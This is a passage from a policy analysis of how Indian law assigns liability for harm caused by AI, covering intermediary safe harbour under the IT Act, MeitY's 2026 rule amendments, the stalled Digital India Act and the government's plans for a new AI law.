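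The amendment does not make clear whether an AI generator is itself an intermediary. SFLC.in, a digital rights organisation in Delhi, thinks it includes such tools by implication, and objects in *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* that this blurs the line between intermediaries and companies that sell software as a service. The wording gives SFLC.in's reading some support. Freshfields reports that intermediaries must warn users about "directing, instructing or otherwise causing" a tool to create unlawful content. That phrase presents the user as the creator, which is how an AI company would want a court to see it.

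On a narrower reading, the duties apply only to a company that already meets the Act's definition of an intermediary, such as X. This reading is safer because a ministry cannot use a rule to widen a definition that Parliament enacted. But if a standalone image generator is not an intermediary, it has no duty under these rules to label its images and no safe harbour to lose. The company most closely involved in making a deepfake would then have fewer duties than the platform that hosts it, although other laws could still make that company liable.

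The broader reading would apply the labelling duties to these generators, but it would also let them argue for immunity. Compliance alone would not be enough, because a generator would still have to show that its images were third-party information and that it had not selected or modified them.

### The minister's reply to Parliament

A member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, asked the government whether chatbots and other generative AI systems are intermediaries. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, replied in writing on 29 July 2026 that the IT Act is technology-neutral and that a system's status depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs.

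This fits the Act, under which a company's status can vary from one record to another, but it doesn't establish whether a chatbot company has immunity. Prasada was also asked whether the government would issue guidelines distinguishing systems that give access to third-party content from those that generate their own. He did not commit to this, saying only that any measures the government considered necessary would follow its usual legislative procedures. His reply therefore doesn't provide the clear classification the committee requested.

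### A proposal to make MeitY's guidelines binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published another draft amendment to the IT Rules. Until then, platforms could contest the ministry's advisories or delay acting on them because no rule tied compliance to safe harbour, as ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains. The proposed rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to comply with the central government's written clarifications, advisories, orders, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines. In August an official said MeitY might issue this rule separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

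Although the rule uses the word "guidelines", as drafted it probably would not make the *India AI Governance Guidelines* compulsory. According to Mondaq, the rule covers only documents that relate to implementing due diligence requirements, specify their legal basis and define their scope. The AI guidelines are a committee's recommendations on subjects ranging from computing power to diplomacy, and they do not invoke a power under the IT Act.

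MeitY could, however, reissue a recommendation, such as publishing transparency reports, as a due diligence guideline under the new rule. A social network that ignored it would then risk losing its safe harbour. A developer that is not an intermediary would be unaffected, so this would cover only part of the AI value chain.

SFLC.in asked MeitY to withdraw the whole draft, arguing that the changes would expand executive control over online speech and weaken constitutional safeguards, according to CIO&Leader's *SFLC.in Urges MeitY to Withdraw Draft IT Rules Amendments*. Tech Observer describes SFLC.in's concern about "censorship by proxy", in which platforms remove lawful posts in advance to avoid losing their protection. Platforms usually lose very little by wrongly deleting a post, but they could face a lawsuit or prosecution for wrongly keeping one.

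### Ranking algorithms and the November 2026 discussions

In January 2026, during the Grok dispute, a government source told The Economic Times that the government was "not keen on removing safe harbour provisions", according to Bhatia. By November, officials were considering withdrawing blanket immunity from social media platforms that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). Only peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with content would be exempt.

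A senior official argued that a platform which decides what happens to a post in this way is "no longer just a pipeline". Another asked who should be responsible if an algorithm inadvertently shows explicit material to a child. The idea followed a dispute in July, when Meta temporarily removed a Facebook video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi and later said this was an error. Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire* describes how that dispute grew into a wider argument about platforms that curate what people see.

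The officials are right that ranking affects how much harm a post does. A defamatory video that an algorithm recommends to a million people is worse than one nobody sees. But almost every large platform ranks posts, if only to filter spam, so the proposal as reported would remove immunity from nearly all of them. Panday, a lawyer NDTV interviewed in August, described a narrower approach in which platforms could lose protection when their algorithms actively curate and amplify illegal content. Platforms would keep their immunity for ordinary ranking, but courts would have to decide when ranking becomes amplification.

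SFLC.in (2026) noted in a 6 November statement that the discussions also covered greater oversight of platforms and advance notice of product changes. Its earlier objection to the March draft is stronger here. Under that draft, a platform could keep its immunity by following the ministry's instructions, but a platform that lost immunity because it ranks posts could regain it only by no longer ranking them. Until then, it would have a strong reason to delete anything that might lead to a claim.

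The discussions are preliminary, and officials told Business Standard that the change would require consultation and an amendment to the IT Act. The same reasoning would be a strong argument against immunity for chatbots, because a company has more influence over the answers its model writes than a platform has over the posts it ranks. But the reported proposal concerns users' posts on social media, so it would not settle how the Act classifies a standalone chatbot.

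## What became of the Digital India Act, and is a liability law now being written?

The Digital India Act, MeitY's planned replacement for the IT Act, stalled before the ministry published a draft. In July 2026 MeitY said it would begin drafting a separate law on AI, but by 6 December it had not released the consultation paper that is supposed to come first. Neither the minister nor the ministry's top official has said in reported remarks whether the law would decide who pays when AI causes harm.

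### The 2023 presentation

MeitY outlined the Digital India Act in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023, in the slide presentation *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023). The ministry argued that the IT Act dated from a time when India had 5.5 million internet users and one type of intermediary. By 2023 it had 850 million users and many types of intermediary, including online shops, search engines, gaming companies, streaming services, telecom providers and AI. MeitY wanted separate rules for each type.

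One slide read, "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?" Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, said that platforms were originally given safe harbour because they had no control over what their users created, and asked whether the immunity was still necessary, according to Lokmat Times' *Centre relooks at 'safe harbour' provision for internet intermediaries in digital era* (2023). Khaitan & Co's *The Digital India Act* (2023) expected a less drastic change, in which intermediaries would keep their immunity as long as they complied with the duties of their class, and some online businesses that were not intermediaries would also have duties.

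When MeitY listed AI as a class of intermediary, it assumed a point that OpenAI and IndiaMART are now disputing in Calcutta. If Parliament had enacted that list and kept safe harbour, OpenAI could have cited the statute to show that ChatGPT was an intermediary. If it had abolished safe harbour, the classification would not have affected immunity, but social networks would have lost their protection for users' posts.

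MeitY also wanted to define "high-risk" AI systems and regulate them through a legal and testing framework. The Act would have given people a right to redress and rights against automated decision-making, and a dedicated body would have settled online disputes. But the presentation didn't distinguish the developer of an AI system from its deployer, or explain how two companies would share a loss.

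### Why the Act stalled

Two weeks after the presentation, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, asked what had happened to the bill, which she said had been due the previous winter. In his written reply, *Digital India Bill* (Rajya Sabha, 2023), Chandrasekhar confirmed that the government had published no draft. According to an undated headline on the government's Digital India website, he said the draft was ready and would be out soon. However, Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) reported in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for legal practitioners, that no draft had yet circulated.

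The closest thing to an official explanation came from S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY. He said in a January 2025 interview that the existing legal framework for AI and intermediaries was satisfactory for the moment, according to Grover (2025), *Will not rush in bringing Digital India Act*. The Act was still stalled in December 2025, according to the headline of Singh (2025), *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*.

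The government probably also made the Act less urgent by pursuing parts of its programme separately. In 2023 MeitY presented the Digital India Act as one of several measures, alongside a data protection act, a data governance policy and changes to criminal law on cybercrime. Parliament passed the data protection act that August and a new criminal code later that year, and MeitY has since tightened the IT Rules. None of these measures settled how to classify an AI service.

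The project could still return in another form. Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive who writes about Indian digital regulation for an association of privacy professionals, suggested in July 2026 that the government might include AI legislation in its long-running revision of the IT Act. Nadkarni (2026) made clear in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that this was a guess.

### How the Act compares with the guidelines

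The *India AI Governance Guidelines* address many of the same problems, but through amendments to existing law:

| | Digital India Act presentation, 2023 | Guidelines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | New statute replacing the IT Act, with rules that the government can update | Existing laws with targeted amendments |
| Classification | Separate rules for each class of intermediary | Clearer legal roles for developers, deployers and users |
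| AI services | A class of intermediary | Status unclear; many probably outside safe harbour |
| Safe harbour | Asks whether it should exist | Asks for clarity on how the IT Act applies to AI |
| High-risk AI | Legal regulation and testing | A risk classification for India, with mostly voluntary measures at first |
| Redress | A dedicated body for online disputes | Complaint channels run by companies |

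Both documents favour updating the legal categories and matching duties to an actor's role. In 2023 MeitY defined roles by the kind of service a company offered, whereas the guidelines committee defines them by a company's position in the AI value chain. The committee's approach is more useful for dividing liability. In the loan chatbot case, a class called "AI" would not distinguish the company that trained the model from the vendor that loaded the wrong loan terms.

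The 2023 plan offered the customer more help enforcing a claim, because she might have been able to take her dispute to the new body. Under the guidelines, she would complain to the bank and, if it refused to pay, depend on existing courts, consumer bodies and regulators.

### The action plan a year later

The committee divided its action plan into short-, medium- and long-term stages but gave no dates for them. For its voluntary accountability measures, such as transparency reports and self-certification, it said MeitY "may" publish a schedule to ensure compliance "in the next 9-12 months". Counted from the release of the guidelines, that period ran from August to November 2026.

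| Item | Planned stage | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance group and expert committee | Short term | Both set up |
| Analysis of gaps in the law | Short term | Part of the governance group's remit; no published analysis known |
| Master circular listing the rules on AI | Short term | None known |
| Clear liability regimes | Short term | None known |
| Compliance schedule | 9 to 12 months | None known |
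| Amendments to existing laws | Medium term | IT Rules amended in February 2026; no AI amendment to the IT Act known |
| New laws for emerging risks | Long term | Officials announced drafting in July 2026 |

The entries marked "none known" are less certain than the others, since officials may have done work they have not published. However, the August instalment of *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) listed the guidelines, the two new bodies and the AI Safety Institute among the institutions and policies India had put in place, but no gap analysis, master circular or liability regime.

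MeitY created the governance group on 13 April 2026 and named it the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* describes it as giving formal effect to the guidelines' recommendation. Its founding memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), copies the committee's proposed functions almost word for word. They include studying regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments, and issuing guidelines to ensure that companies are accountable for complying with local laws. The memorandum doesn't mention liability or compensation.

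However, MeitY changed the group's proposed membership. The committee had suggested that the Principal Scientific Adviser chair it and that regulators such as the Reserve Bank and SEBI take part. Instead, the minister for electronics and IT chairs it, and the listed members include economic and national security officials but no sector regulators. This could matter for liability when the group discusses changes to the law, because SEBI already has a rule on responsibility for AI and the Reserve Bank's committee has proposed one for banks. The group can still consult the regulators.

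MeitY also gave the group several economic tasks, such as assessing which jobs AI will affect and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". A separate Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group, according to Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*.

The gap analysis may be the most important omission. The committee called a review of existing laws an "urgent need". For example, it wanted officials to check whether the law against prenatal sex selection covers the use of AI models to analyse radiology images, which could reveal the sex of a foetus. A similar review of compensation law could establish whether software is a product and whether a developer owes anything to a deployer's customers. Without that review, it's hard to know how much a new AI law would have to add.

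### The turn towards an AI law in 2026

As late as 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha that a single AI law spanning sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law* (Bansal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser also argued for relying on existing legal instruments.

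The first sign of a change came in April from unnamed officials, who expected the AIGEG to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots, according to Aryan (2026) in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. The framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, so a foreign developer could not avoid it by leaving local sales to an Indian deployer. One official said that AI companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws", which could mean liability to victims or only government penalties for breaking rules.

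Ministers and senior officials then began to speak on the record. On 11 June the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000, Nadkarni reports. On 3 July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Six days later he said that the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting, but that he could not comment on when legislation would come out.

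The most direct report about liability is ओझा (2026), *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी* ("Preparing strict rules on AI"), published on 22 July in the Hindi edition of Business Standard. According to the report, the government was reviewing safe harbour and the liability of AI companies as part of its plans for a new law. The law might also establish a broad risk framework that companies would have to follow when launching AI services in India. The report describes options under consideration, and the government has not published a proposal containing them.

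*India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) reports that on 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days and said it would form the basis for regulating AI. The paper would cover safety, skills, inclusion and the prevention of harm. He also said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the technology itself. *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (Prokerala, 2026) adds that he wanted industry to take primary responsibility for tackling AI's risks, though he did not say whether that included paying for harm.

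Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and now required legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He now expected the paper in the "coming weeks". EconoTimes notes that he proposed no specific obligations and did not explain what had changed the government's mind.

By 6 December the consultation paper was about a month late. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, and the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

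The law therefore has several stages to go. In his 2023 reply on the Digital India Act, Chandrasekhar said the government usually publishes a draft for comment, obtains Cabinet approval and then introduces a bill in Parliament. A consultation paper comes before the draft.

The reported reasons for the law also have more to do with security than with compensation. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Krishnan made his July remarks at a cybersecurity event, where he said new threats might require a new law. Vaishnaw has emphasised safety and deepfakes. A law designed for these risks might require developers to test their models and report dangerous flaws, but still give the bank's customer no way to recover her 20,000 rupees.

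### Amending existing laws or writing a new one

In December 2025, Krishnan said the government preferred to avoid new AI legislation unless it was absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025). The guidelines committee also favoured relying on existing law, but wanted targeted amendments. Probir Roy Chowdhury, a partner at the law firm JSA, described this "gradual alignment of existing laws" as a deliberate policy choice in the firm's *India chalks out a roadmap for AI, notifies rules for DPDP Act* (2025).

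For liability, the main advantage of amendments is that they can be small. Parliament could add software to the Consumer Protection Act's definition of a product, which would make it easier for the bank's customer to bring a product liability claim against the vendor or the model company. It could also amend the IT Act to specify when a chatbot has safe harbour. Neither change would require a new regulator or a general definition of AI.

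Regulators and courts can also act without waiting for Parliament. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI models that banks obtain from other companies. In August the Bombay High Court ordered social media platforms to remove deepfakes about a government minister and his family. According to Nadkarni, the court also asked why platforms lacked effective ways to deal with clearly abusive material without making victims go to court. Many victims cannot afford a court case, and removing a video does not compensate them for the harm it has already done.

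The weakness of amending laws one at a time is that each can keep its own rule about who is responsible, as data protection law and SEBI's regulations do now. If Parliament amended consumer law to divide a loss among several companies, those other rules would not change.

Supporters of a separate statute think the existing laws are too old or too scattered. Vaishnaw argues that the IT Act is too old. Nadkarni thinks a central law might bring structure and clarity to India's growing collection of principles, sector rules and court decisions. Such a law could define developers and deployers once, determine whether each owes only its own share, and give victims in every sector access to technical evidence. The unnamed official quoted in April argued that AI presents challenges that the rules for internet companies don't address.

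But a new statute could add to the confusion if Parliament did not specify how it relates to existing laws. For example, if it made a broker and a developer share the cost of a chatbot's mistake, the broker would still be solely responsible to SEBI, and a court might have to decide whether that affected the client's claim. Nadkarni notes that the proposed law's scope and its relationship with existing legislation are not yet known.

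Krishnan's change of position is less of a reversal than it looks. The guidelines committee rejected a separate law only "at this stage" and included new laws in its long-term plans, and Krishnan says he and Vaishnaw had always intended to consider regulation when the time was right. The government has changed the order, announcing work on a new law before publishing the gap analysis or the liability regimes that the committee wanted first.

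Parliament could also do both. It could amend the definition of a product soon, which would help people with consumer claims, and use the AI law to settle the harder question of how companies share a loss.
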